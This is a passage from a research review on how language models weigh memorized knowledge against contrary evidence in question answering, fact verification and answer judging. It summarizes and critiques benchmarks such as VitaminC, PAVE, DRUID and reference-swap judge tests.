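Most models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, mostly kept their memorized answers when the contrary evidence was made by swapping names, but they nearly always changed their answers when given only fluent contrary passages. With these passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT, 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 15.8 percent for PaLM2, the highest of the eight models. Results varied more on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions are closer to claim verification. The ratio was 13.0 percent for GPT-4 and 44.9 percent for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

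The two methods seem to err in opposite directions. A swap leaves cues that favour the old answer, so a model that responds to them will appear to ignore its evidence. A generated passage removes those cues and adds arguments for the new answer. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the government's official website as proof. Few retrieved documents argue so directly for a single answer, so the low ratios probably understate how often a model would rely on memory when its evidence is vague or incomplete.

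A model can answer wrongly on altered evidence because it relied on memory or because it misread the text. To distinguish these causes, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, included passages about imaginary things, of which a model can have no memory. They wrote 50 questions each for true passages such as "Bigos is a stew", false ones such as "Bigos is a cake", and imaginary ones such as "Zorg is a stew". Answers were scored out of 100 by word overlap with the right answer. All the models scored nearly perfectly on the imaginary set, but GPT-3.5 scored below 70 on the false set, so its errors there came from the conflict with memory rather than from poor reading. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral handled plain contradictions well, but they also relied on memory when the text was hypothetical, as in "Bigos could have been a cake".

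Contrary text also had a strong effect in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), where placing a counterfactual statement before the question cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4 to 22.4 percent. Accuracy fell even when the added text was true or was the model's own earlier answer, so part of the drop must come from the presence of extra text, whatever its content.

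### Confirmation bias when both sides appear

A search usually returns several documents, which may disagree. Xie and colleagues tested this by showing each model both its own background passage and the contrary one. Adding the model's own passage raised GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA from 8.9 to 65.4 percent and ChatGPT's from 3.7 to 43.0 percent. Xie and colleagues call this preference for evidence that agrees with the model's parametric knowledge confirmation bias.

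The rise alone does not show a bias toward memory. A reader with no memory, given one passage on each side, would pick the memory answer half the time, and ChatGPT's 43.0 percent is below that. The test with two passages on each side is better evidence of a bias, since all eight models picked the memory answer more than half the time on PopQA, at rates from 53.9 to 75.7 percent. GPT-4 also kept its own answer 50.3 percent of the time when two passages contradicted it and one supported it.

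For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than memory did. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33.3 percent when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 82.8 percent when the contrary passage came first, so it largely favoured whichever passage came last. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed, at 60.9 and 62.7 percent. The evidence for confirmation bias is therefore much stronger for GPT-4 than for Llama2-7B.

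A verifier with this bias could pass a test in which all the evidence contradicts its memory, yet still override good evidence in practice if just one retrieved passage matched its memory.

### Real revisions that reverse the label

Wikipedia's edit history contains contrary evidence that was not written for an experiment. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used it to build VitaminC, a claim verification dataset. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to select about 305,000 edited sentences. Annotators judged that 35 percent of these edits changed a fact. For each of those edits, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes and, where possible, a second claim for which the reverse is true.

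One edit changed the reported sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million units. The old sentence supports a claim that sales were under 5 million, and the new one refutes it. Real edits produced 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. Because real edits mostly concern facts that change often, annotators produced another 163,180 pairs by altering sentences from FEVER. In a sample of the claims based on real edits, 48 percent were about quantities.

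The pairing also prevents a model from guessing labels from the wording of claims alone, as it can in FEVER, because the same claim appears with both supporting and contradicting evidence. A classifier given only the claims scored 50 percent on the real revisions, no better than always answering "supported".

Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on FEVER and then gave it FEVER claims with contrasting evidence. It changed its verdict on only 56 percent of them. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86 percent. The FEVER-trained model was therefore often insensitive to its evidence, but the result doesn't show why, because VitaminC does not record prior verdicts and a model with no relevant memory could also miss a changed digit.

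A few trials on GPT-3 show that poor number matching is easy to mistake for an override. The claim was that fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon. GPT-3 correctly rejected it when the evidence gave a population of 91,757, but wrongly rejected it again when the figure was 86,205. It also failed to confirm that "approximately 86k" people live there, and agreed only when the claim repeated the exact figure. A remembered verdict could explain the repeated rejection, but poor number matching would explain all of these results without any memory of Beaverton.

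Current models do much better on such pairs. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which the two versions of the evidence differ only by a number. Without extra training, the model got 90.96 percent of the individual cases right, and both versions right in 84.25 percent of the pairs. Pair accuracy is more useful here because a verifier that always followed memory would give the same verdict twice, getting half the cases right but none of the pairs. An override makes at least one verdict in a pair wrong, so overrides can have affected at most 15.75 percent of these pairs. Training on VitaminC raised pair accuracy to 96.56 percent.

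Some of the remaining errors have other causes. Aarnes and Setty also trained a version of the model on claims with altered numbers, and its pair accuracy on VitaminC fell to 54.45 percent. It accepted evidence of $24.9 million as support for a claim of "more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) joins the two versions of a VitaminC sentence for each of 250 claims, which gives a fact-checking counterpart to Xie and colleagues' two-sided test. Models could return a verdict that takes neither side, but four recent models still gave a one-sided verdict on 24 to 38 percent of the claims. Those rates do not show whether the models chose the side that matched their memory, so they are not by themselves evidence of confirmation bias.

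### How PAVE applies the method to fact-checking

Sun and colleagues combined these techniques in PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), which records each model's prior verdict before showing it any evidence. For the counterfactual part, they drew 10,866 claims from three collections. Two come from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, and the third, QuanTemp, contains claims about numbers. Each claim has a true or false label and a piece of "gold" evidence, which the benchmark treats as correct.

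They used GPT-4o to alter this evidence in two ways. For an entity alteration, which follows Longpre and colleagues' approach, it picked out the names, dates and places that bear on the verdict and replaced each with another of the same type, such as Oman for Yemen. For a semantic alteration, which follows Xie and colleagues' approach, it wrote realistic but fabricated evidence for the opposite verdict.

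The seven models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi-4, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B. Sun and colleagues asked each of them for a verdict on the claim alone, repeated the question, and averaged their main results over ten runs. They dropped claims on which a model refused to answer. The rest fell into four states:

| | Same verdict in every run | Verdict varies |
|---|---|---|
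| **Prior verdict right** | Confident and right | Uncertain but right |
| **Prior verdict wrong** | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong |

The evidence that a model then received depended on whether its prior verdict was right. If it was wrong, the model got the gold evidence, and the Correction Rate (CR) is the share of these claims on which it switched to the right verdict. If it was right, the model got altered evidence, and the Persistence Rate (PR) is the share on which it kept the right verdict. With two labels, these are the complements of the prior bias and context bias that Wu and colleagues defined. The Margin combines them:

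Margin = CR + PR − 1

Suppose a model judges 200 claims from memory and gets 120 right and 80 wrong. When given altered evidence for the 120 it got right, it keeps the right verdict on 90, so PR is 0.75. When given gold evidence for the 80 it got wrong, it corrects 48, so CR is 0.60. The Margin is 0.60 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.35, which is the difference between how often gold evidence corrected a wrong verdict (60 percent) and how often altered evidence changed a right one (25 percent).

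A verifier that always followed its evidence would have a CR of 1 and a PR of 0, for a Margin of 0. One that always followed memory would also score 0, with the two rates reversed. The Margin therefore measures how well a model distinguishes good evidence from bad, but not which source it prefers. Measuring overrides requires looking at the two rates separately. PR is the rate of useful overrides and 1 − CR is the rate of harmful ones, provided the evidence warrants the verdict the benchmark assigns to it.

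### Results on altered evidence

Sun and colleagues report a Margin of +0.235 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.661 for Llama3-8B, the best and worst of the seven. These figures are not on the scale that the formula suggests. They calculated one Margin for confident prior verdicts and another for uncertain ones, then added the two. For DeepSeek-V3 the sum is

(0.4075 + 0.7170 − 1) + (0.6699 + 0.4405 − 1) = 0.1245 + 0.1104 = 0.235

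The reported Margins can therefore run from −2 to +2. The sum also gives both groups equal weight, although DeepSeek-V3 was uncertain about only 7 percent of the claims. The table pools all the claims, using the before-and-after rates that Sun and colleagues report, and applies the formula once:

| Model | Right from memory | PR | CR | Pooled Margin | Reported Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 70% | 43% | +0.14 | +0.235 |
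| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 55% | 52% | +0.07 | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49% | 53% | +0.02 | −0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 62% | 27% | −0.11 | −0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 51% | 32% | −0.17 | −0.115 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 40% | 27% | −0.33 | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 31% | 34% | −0.36 | −0.661 |

Pooling changes the ranking only by putting Mistral-7B ahead of Qwen3-32B, but it makes Llama3-8B look only slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Mistral-7B's numbers are hard to interpret. Guessing between two labels should give about 50 percent, so its score of 14.7 percent probably reflects a bias in its answers or the way inconsistent answers were scored.

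Qwen3-32B was by far the most accurate from memory, with 87.7 percent of its verdicts right. After it saw altered evidence, it was still right on 44.7 percent of the claims. That figure counts only claims it had judged correctly beforehand, so the altered evidence reversed about half of its correct verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 fell less, from 64.2 to 45.1 percent.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the two models reverses, and that a model that is accurate from memory does not necessarily handle conflicts reliably. The second conclusion is well supported, but the reversal is much less secure because the two final figures differ by only 0.4 points and Qwen3-32B's results were unstable. Its persistence on confident verdicts had a standard deviation of about 23 points, compared with 2 for DeepSeek-V3.

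Confidence made errors harder to correct. All seven models corrected wrong verdicts more often when given gold evidence if those verdicts had varied between runs than if they had been consistent. GPT-4o-mini corrected 58 percent of its uncertain errors but only 25 percent of its confident ones. Confidence protected correct verdicts less. Qwen3-32B and Llama3-8B kept their confident correct verdicts slightly less often than their uncertain ones.

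Fabricated passages also misled every model except Llama3-8B more often than swapped entities did, as expected from Xie and colleagues' results.

### Prompt, labels and weak evidence

Taken at face value, these results show that harmful overrides are very common. The models kept a wrong verdict despite gold evidence on 47 to 73 percent of the claims they had misjudged. In Xie and colleagues' tests on PopQA, no model kept its memory answer more than 16 percent of the time when all the evidence contradicted it. The models and tasks differ, but several features of PAVE could also have raised its figures.

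PAVE's prompt asks for a verdict "based on the provided information and your internal knowledge", so it allows a model to rely on its memory over the evidence. Many other verifiers are told to use only the evidence. PAVE tests how well a model weighs the two sources when it may use both, so it doesn't show how often a model would use its memory when told not to.

Having only two labels is another difficulty. If the evidence for a claim about air strikes in Yemen now describes strikes in Oman, it neither supports nor refutes the claim, and the natural verdict is "not enough information". A model limited to "support" and "refute" must choose on some other basis, and memory is an obvious one. PAVE would record this reliance on memory as persistence. Three annotators checked 100 altered passages, and by majority vote only 88 percent gave the misleading signal that Sun and colleagues intended.

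That check did not cover the gold evidence, some of which is weak. One false claim is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The gold evidence says that Romney signed the law nearly five years earlier and that many people saw it as a blueprint for federal legislation, which has no bearing on the state's finances. For a claim that Michigan had lost 160,000 jobs to trade agreements, the gold evidence mostly repeats the claim. A model that keeps its prior verdict after reading such weak evidence has not overridden anything substantive.

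Altered evidence changed Llama3-8B's correct verdicts 69 percent of the time, while gold evidence changed its wrong ones only 34 percent of the time. This gap is unexpected if the model relied only on memory, which should rarely let either kind of evidence change its verdicts, or only on evidence, which should usually let both. The altered evidence may have been more persuasive because GPT-4o wrote it specifically to reverse the verdict. The claims that Llama3-8B got wrong may also have been harder to judge from any evidence. To separate these explanations, the same writer would have to produce passages for both verdicts on every claim.

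Sun and colleagues also tested Phi-4 and Llama3-8B on 3,000 health claims from the PUBHEALTH dataset, with additional labels such as "unproven". They described the outcome as consistent with their main results, but Llama3-8B's results were quite different. It still kept only about 31 percent of its confident correct verdicts, but it corrected 74 percent of its confident errors, up from 31 percent, and its reported Margin rose from −0.661 to −0.007. Both the labels and the evidence changed, so it's unclear which caused the difference. Still, the change is so large that the low correction rate in the main test is hard to regard as a fixed trait of the model.

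## What decides whether memory or evidence wins

How often a model's memory overrides the evidence varies with how firmly the model has learned the fact, how the evidence presents its answer, whether the model has already given an answer, and which source it is instructed to use. Most experiments on these factors use short factual questions instead of claims, because it is easy to tell whether the answer to a question came from memory or from a document.

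### Strength of the memory

Researchers cannot directly look up how well a model has stored a fact, so they use substitutes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, asked each question in seven different wordings and grouped the answers that agreed. If group i contains Nᵢ of the seven answers, the strength of the memory is

S = Σ (Nᵢ / 7) · log(Nᵢ / 7)

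The score is 0 when all seven answers agree and about −1.95 when they all differ. If one answer differs from the rest, the score is −0.41. Li and colleagues' strongest band ran from −0.25 to 0, so it contained only questions that a model had answered the same way all seven times.

They then showed each model one sentence stating a different answer and had it choose between its memory answer, the new answer and "uncertain". All six models chose the memory answer more often as memory strength rose. The models also chose it more often on Natural Questions, whose subjects are mostly well known, than on PopQA, which has many obscure ones. GPT-4 kept its memory answer on 50 percent of the Natural Questions items and 13 percent of the PopQA items.

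Memory strength explains much less about the differences between models. Claude 3.5 had high memory strength on average, but it kept its memory answer on only 2 percent of Natural Questions and chose "uncertain" on 42 percent. LLaMA3.2-3B had the lowest memory strength but kept its answer on 26 percent, the second-highest rate after GPT-4.

How often a name appears in ordinary text can serve as an easily obtained estimate of how often it appeared in a model's training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models by giving them statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking for the capital. In 17 of the models, answers from memory were clearly more common for countries whose names appear often. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare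 facts firmly, or that word frequency is a poor guide to what was in the training data. If the first explanation is right, name frequency will become less informative as training sets grow.

For claims, the closest measure comes from PAVE, which counts a prior verdict as confident if it never varies between runs. Sun and colleagues found that when their models were correct, the consistent verdicts were mostly refutations and the varying ones were mostly "supported". They conclude that models are more confident in refuting false claims than in confirming true ones. But a model that refutes by default would also refute consistently, so this measure can't distinguish a firmly stored fact from a general tendency to refute.

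### How the evidence presents its answer

Li and colleagues also varied the evidence while keeping its answer the same. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions on which each model kept its memory answer:

| Evidence | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 50.0 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3 | 22.1 | 11.8 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
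| Three sentences with added detail | 39.9 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| The sentence and two sentences of detail | 28.7 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

The last two rows cover slightly fewer questions, on which one direct sentence gave 48.8, 18.7 and 23.2 percent.

Giving GPT-4 two paraphrases of the evidence cut its answers from memory by more than three-quarters, even though the paraphrases added no information. Repeating the evidence verbatim also worked on GPT-4 but not on ChatGPT. This effect can help a claim verifier follow evidence over memory. But a web search often returns several pages that reword the same report, and a verifier may treat them as stronger evidence than a single page even though they all have one source.

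All 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested followed the text more often when a fluent, coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single contrary sentence. The median increase was 19 percentage points. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' results on fluent passages. However, extra length alone can also change the rate. An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the contrary sentence and the question, raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the sentence from 29 to 93 percent. The same kind of paragraph lowered the rate in many other models, by as much as 39 points.

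### Real claims and retrieved pages

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such effects hold outside synthetic text. Its dataset, DRUID, contains 5,490 pairs of claims and passages. The 1,329 claims come from fact-checking sites, and most of the passages were found by web search. Annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it, or was insufficient to decide. About half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position or were insufficient, whereas synthetic passages nearly always support or refute the claim.

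Hagström and colleagues measured how far each passage moved a model's probabilities for the answers "true", "false" and "none". If p₀ is the probability of an answer without the passage and p₁ the probability with it, the change is scaled by the room available:

Δ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if the probability rises, and (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ if it falls

A passage's ACU score is the average of the three scaled changes, with the sign reversed for answers whose probability should fall. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the evidence. For example, a refuting passage might lower the probability of "true" from 0.8 to 0.5, raise "false" from 0.1 to 0.4 and leave "none" at 0.1. The three scaled changes are then −0.375, 0.333 and 0, so the score is (0.375 + 0.333 + 0) / 3 = 0.24. The model has moved toward the evidence, but its most likely answer is still "true", so a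 positive score does not rule out an override.

One study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on DRUID and two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and one built by Xie and colleagues. On the synthetic sets, the models used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often moved them in the wrong direction. Movement in the wrong direction was rare on DRUID, so some of the resistance in earlier experiments seems to come from the artificial text. Conflicts with memory were still frequent in DRUID, where Llama's prior verdict contradicted 58 percent of the supporting passages, compared with 97 percent in CounterFact.

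Most individual features of a passage had little relation to how much the models used it. Word overlap between claim and evidence was the best predictor for supporting passages in Xie and colleagues' data, but it predicted little in DRUID. Llama made less use of refuting passages when they were long. Both models made more use of refuting passages from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suggest this may be because these articles discuss the claim directly and assertively, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that direct sentences are effective. However, these are correlations in two fairly small models. Each DRUID pair also contains only one passage, so the dataset cannot show whether several paraphrased pages sway a verifier on real claims.

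### An answer already given

A model is also less likely to follow contrary information when the prompt shows its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it a fictitious second model's answer and told it how accurate that model was. In half of the trials the prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

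When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, the model changed its answer 85.0 percent of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2 percent of the time if it was visible. Its knowledge of geography was the same in both cases, so the visible answer made the difference. Simple copying doesn't explain this effect. In an easy task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma a wrong answer as if it were its own, and it changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with only 8.8 percent for its real answers.

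With the first answer hidden, initial confidence worked almost like a threshold. Told that the adviser was right 50 percent of the time, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77 and usually kept its answer if it was above. An adviser with that record on a two-way choice gives no information, so Gemma switched too easily. The threshold rose to 0.96 for an adviser that was right 70 percent of the time.

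In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used contrary documents to test commitment in newer models. The 450 questions came from PopQA and asked for facts such as a film's director or a politician's father. They fell into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Each document was one sentence stating a wrong answer of the right type.

In one version, the model saw only the document and the question. In another, the prompt first told it what it had previously answered. In a third, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own turn in a conversation, and the next message introduced the document with "New source disagrees." The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model followed the document. The last two columns divide the conversation results by the fame of the subject, leaving out the middle group:

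| Model | Document alone | Told of its answer | After its own answer | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

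After the models had answered, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds that they followed the document by 31 to 40 percent. The effect was weak in Gemini and was no longer statistically significant when Jeripity Venkata counted hedged answers separately.

Commitment may not explain the whole drop between the first and third columns. Only the conversation version included the phrase "New source disagrees", which alerts the model to a conflict that the other prompts leave unstated. Kumaran and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of commitment better because little changed except whether the first answer was visible. DeepSeek's low figure also overstates the role of memory, since DeepSeek gave neither answer in 25.5 percent of the conversations.

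All the documents were false, so a model that kept a correct answer was overriding the evidence usefully. Without a document, the models had answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. When told its earlier answer, Llama resisted the document more often if that answer was correct. It followed the document on 56.6 percent of the questions it had got right and 83.0 percent of those it had got wrong. These results don't show whether good evidence can correct a firmly held error, and PAVE's results on confident errors are less encouraging.

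Some documents were also easy for a model to reject even if it didn't remember the correct answer. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of US senator Rand Paul. When Jeripity Venkata removed the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the document on its own, the effect of fame in the conversations shrank by more than half but didn't disappear.

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree because they mix three situations. Document quality matters most when a document appears alone, memory strength when the model's own answer is also present, and the instructions when they name a source. The distinction is useful, but the first two situations overlap because memory can matter even when a document appears alone. Llama followed a document shown alone on 94.7 percent of the questions about obscure subjects but only 72.0 percent of those about famous ones. GPT-4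 kept its memory answer on half of the Natural Questions items used by Li and colleagues, although it had not given an answer earlier in the conversation.

One possible reason is that Li and colleagues listed the remembered answer among the options, which put it in the prompt. A claim that matches the verifier's memory also puts the remembered answer in the prompt. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites earlier work showing that models are more likely to keep a remembered answer if it appears anywhere in the input. Verifying a claim may therefore be closer to the conversation test than to the document-alone test, although neither Li and colleagues nor Jeripity Venkata tested this on claims.

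The effect could also matter for systems that record a provisional verdict before they search for evidence. The model may not need to have given the verdict itself. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that eight models endorsed moral positions more often when the prompt described those positions as the model's own earlier judgment, including positions they had never independently held. Factual answers seem less sensitive, since merely telling Claude and GPT-5.5 what they had said had little effect.

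### Famous facts and changing facts

Page views indicate how widely known a subject is, but a model may also have seen several versions of a fact because the fact changes. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, to estimate which facts change. They classed a PopQA fact as changing if editors had revised it more than once, and as static if they had never revised it. They also collected disputed facts from edits that Wikipedia users had repeatedly reversed.

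Three models of about 7 billion parameters each received a passage with either the original answer or a substitute. All three updated changing facts less readily than static ones, although having seen more than one version of a fact might be expected to make updating easier. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78.4 percent of the static cases and 61.0 percent of the changing ones.

Overrides explain only a small part of this 17-point difference. The share of cases in which Llama-2 kept its original, conflicting answer rose by 3 points, from 6.2 to 9.4 percent. In most of the remaining cases, it must have switched to an answer that matched neither its memory nor the passage. Its memory was also poor, as it correctly answered only 13 percent of the static questions and 10 percent of the changing ones without a passage.

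Still, the number of edits predicted a passage's influence better than the subject's popularity did. The number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with how far a passage shifted Llama-2's answers, while the correlation for popularity was 0.10 in absolute value. Augenstein takes this as a sign that systems need something better than popularity to predict whether a model will use its context.

Jeripity Venkata found the reverse in an analysis that included both measures. Page views strongly predicted resistance, but edits did not (coefficient 0.02, p = 0.89). Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement to subject matter, because PopQA mostly covers stable facts about creative works. But Marjanović and colleagues also took their static and changing facts from PopQA, so subject matter cannot fully explain the disagreement.

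The difference more likely comes from what each study counted. Jeripity Venkata counted every edit to a subject's Wikidata entry, so any change to Rand Paul's entry counts toward the question of who his father is. Marjanović and colleagues counted only edits to the specific fact, and they chose their sample so that about half of the non-disputed facts had been edited. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the broader count may hide an effect. Jeripity Venkata's null result also comes from larger models that had already committed to an answer, while Marjanović and colleagues gave smaller models a passage without any earlier answer. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether models resist evidence on facts that change.

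### Instructions and the kind of task

Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study. Five models answered 100 of the questions under two prompts. The first contained an instruction to use only the document, and all five models followed the document essentially every time. The second contained an instruction to use their own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. Under this prompt, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6 percent of the time, Claude 8 percent, Gemini 12 percent, Llama 51 percent and DeepSeek 71 percent. The subject's fame still mattered under this prompt. Llama followed the false document on 56 percent of the questions about obscure subjects and 27 percent of those about famous ones.

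The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95 percent of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". They used raw text prompts without the usual chat format, so the difference may be smaller in a deployed verifier.

Other experiments suggest that telling a model to use only the document is less effective than Jeripity Venkata's results imply. Sun, Bai and Dredze recorded six models' answers from memory, asking each question in several wordings, and then supplied passages that agreed with those answers or contradicted them, either plausibly or absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage attributed the grooves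 to Mars's gravity and an absurd one attributed them to a dance party. Depending on the task, the models had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or report both answers.

Contradictions made little difference to copying but lowered performance on the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. When it had to answer from memory alone, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed, 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction and 71.8 percent with an absurd one. Conflict therefore caused errors both when the model was told to use the passage and when it was told to use its memory.

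These results probably differ from Jeripity Venkata's because of how much interpretation the text required. Jeripity Venkata's documents stated the answer in one sentence, so the model could follow them almost by copying. The passages in *Task Matters* could require paraphrase or inference, as evidence for a claim often does. McKenna and colleagues likewise found that telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether statements were true hardly changed its judgments about what follows from a premise. The near-perfect rate at which models followed one-sentence documents is therefore best treated as an upper limit for verifiers.

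Claim verification can fall into more than one of these kinds of task. Sun, Bai and Dredze mention it as an example of a task that may need little context or may require a careful combination of context and memory, but they do not test it. Under FEVER's rule it is a passage-only task, though a verifier still needs some background knowledge to interpret the evidence, such as knowing that dual citizenship is possible in the Shakira example. Under PAVE's prompt it is a mixed task, because the model may also use its own knowledge. Override rates from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

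*Task Matters* tests GPT-4o as a judge, which is the paper's closest task to claim verification. GPT-4o had to decide whether another model's answer matched a reference answer. One question asked whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The other model also answered "yes", but it repeated the supplied passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 examples, its agreement with human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small, and some disagreements may not come from memory. But in the toothache case, GPT-4o used its parametric knowledge of dentistry when the task was only to compare two texts.

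## Model size, model generation and reasoning

GPT-4o, which misjudged the toothache answer, dates from 2024, and a larger or newer model might have followed the reference answer. Studies that compare models often mix differences in size, generation and reasoning. Size is the number of parameters, and its effect is best studied by comparing models from one release. Generation is the release a model belongs to, and a new release also brings new training data and methods. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in generation and reasoning, and perhaps in size, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

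Larger models could be either more or less likely to override the evidence. They remember more, so they have more knowledge that could override it. Li and colleagues found that memory strength, the consistency of a model's answers across rewordings, rises with scale. But larger models also follow instructions better, and verification prompts usually include an instruction to use only the evidence. The effect of greater memory may be modest for claims. When Bernardelle and colleagues tested models on claims without evidence, Llama-3.1-70B clearly beat the 8B version on only one of the three datasets.

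### Swapping the reference answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of other models' answers. A judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change.

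For each question, Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In a random swap, the replacement was an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the reference changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o then wrote a candidate answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings:

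| Reference | Candidate | Judgment the reference calls for | Judgment from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct |

Let A₀ be a judge's average accuracy on the two pairings with the original reference, and A₁ its average on the two with the swapped one. The accuracy gap is

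Gap = A₀ − A₁

A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of 0, and one that always followed a correct memory would have a gap of 100 points. A gap of 50 points is ambiguous because different rules can produce it. A judge that accepts a candidate only if it matches both the reference and the judge's memory has this gap, getting the third pairing wrong and the fourth right. A judge that accepts a candidate matching either source has the same gap, but gets the third pairing right and the fourth wrong.

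The table therefore shows the two swapped pairings separately, for random swaps on SciQ. A judge that followed the reference would score 100 in each of the first two columns. The last column gives the gap for random swaps, averaged over all four datasets.

| Judge | Accepts the swapped answer (%) | Rejects the original answer (%) | SciQ gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 31 |
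| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.6 | 87.5 | 41.1 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 42.1 | 59.8 | 33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18.2 | 96.2 | 42.3 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 23.3 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 | 57.6 | 26 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3 | 91.2 | 44.3 | 26 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7 | 83.9 | 49.3 | 30 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 92.7 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 17 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 94.4 | 74.6 | 13.8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 | 48.7 | 36 |
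| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 81.2 | 41.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 | 2.3 | 2 |

With the original SciQ references, every judge was at least 92 percent accurate. When the references were swapped for ones with different answers, GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B failed mostly by rejecting candidates that matched the new reference, apparently because it conflicted with their parametric knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B also accepted the original answer more than half the time, although it contradicted the new reference.

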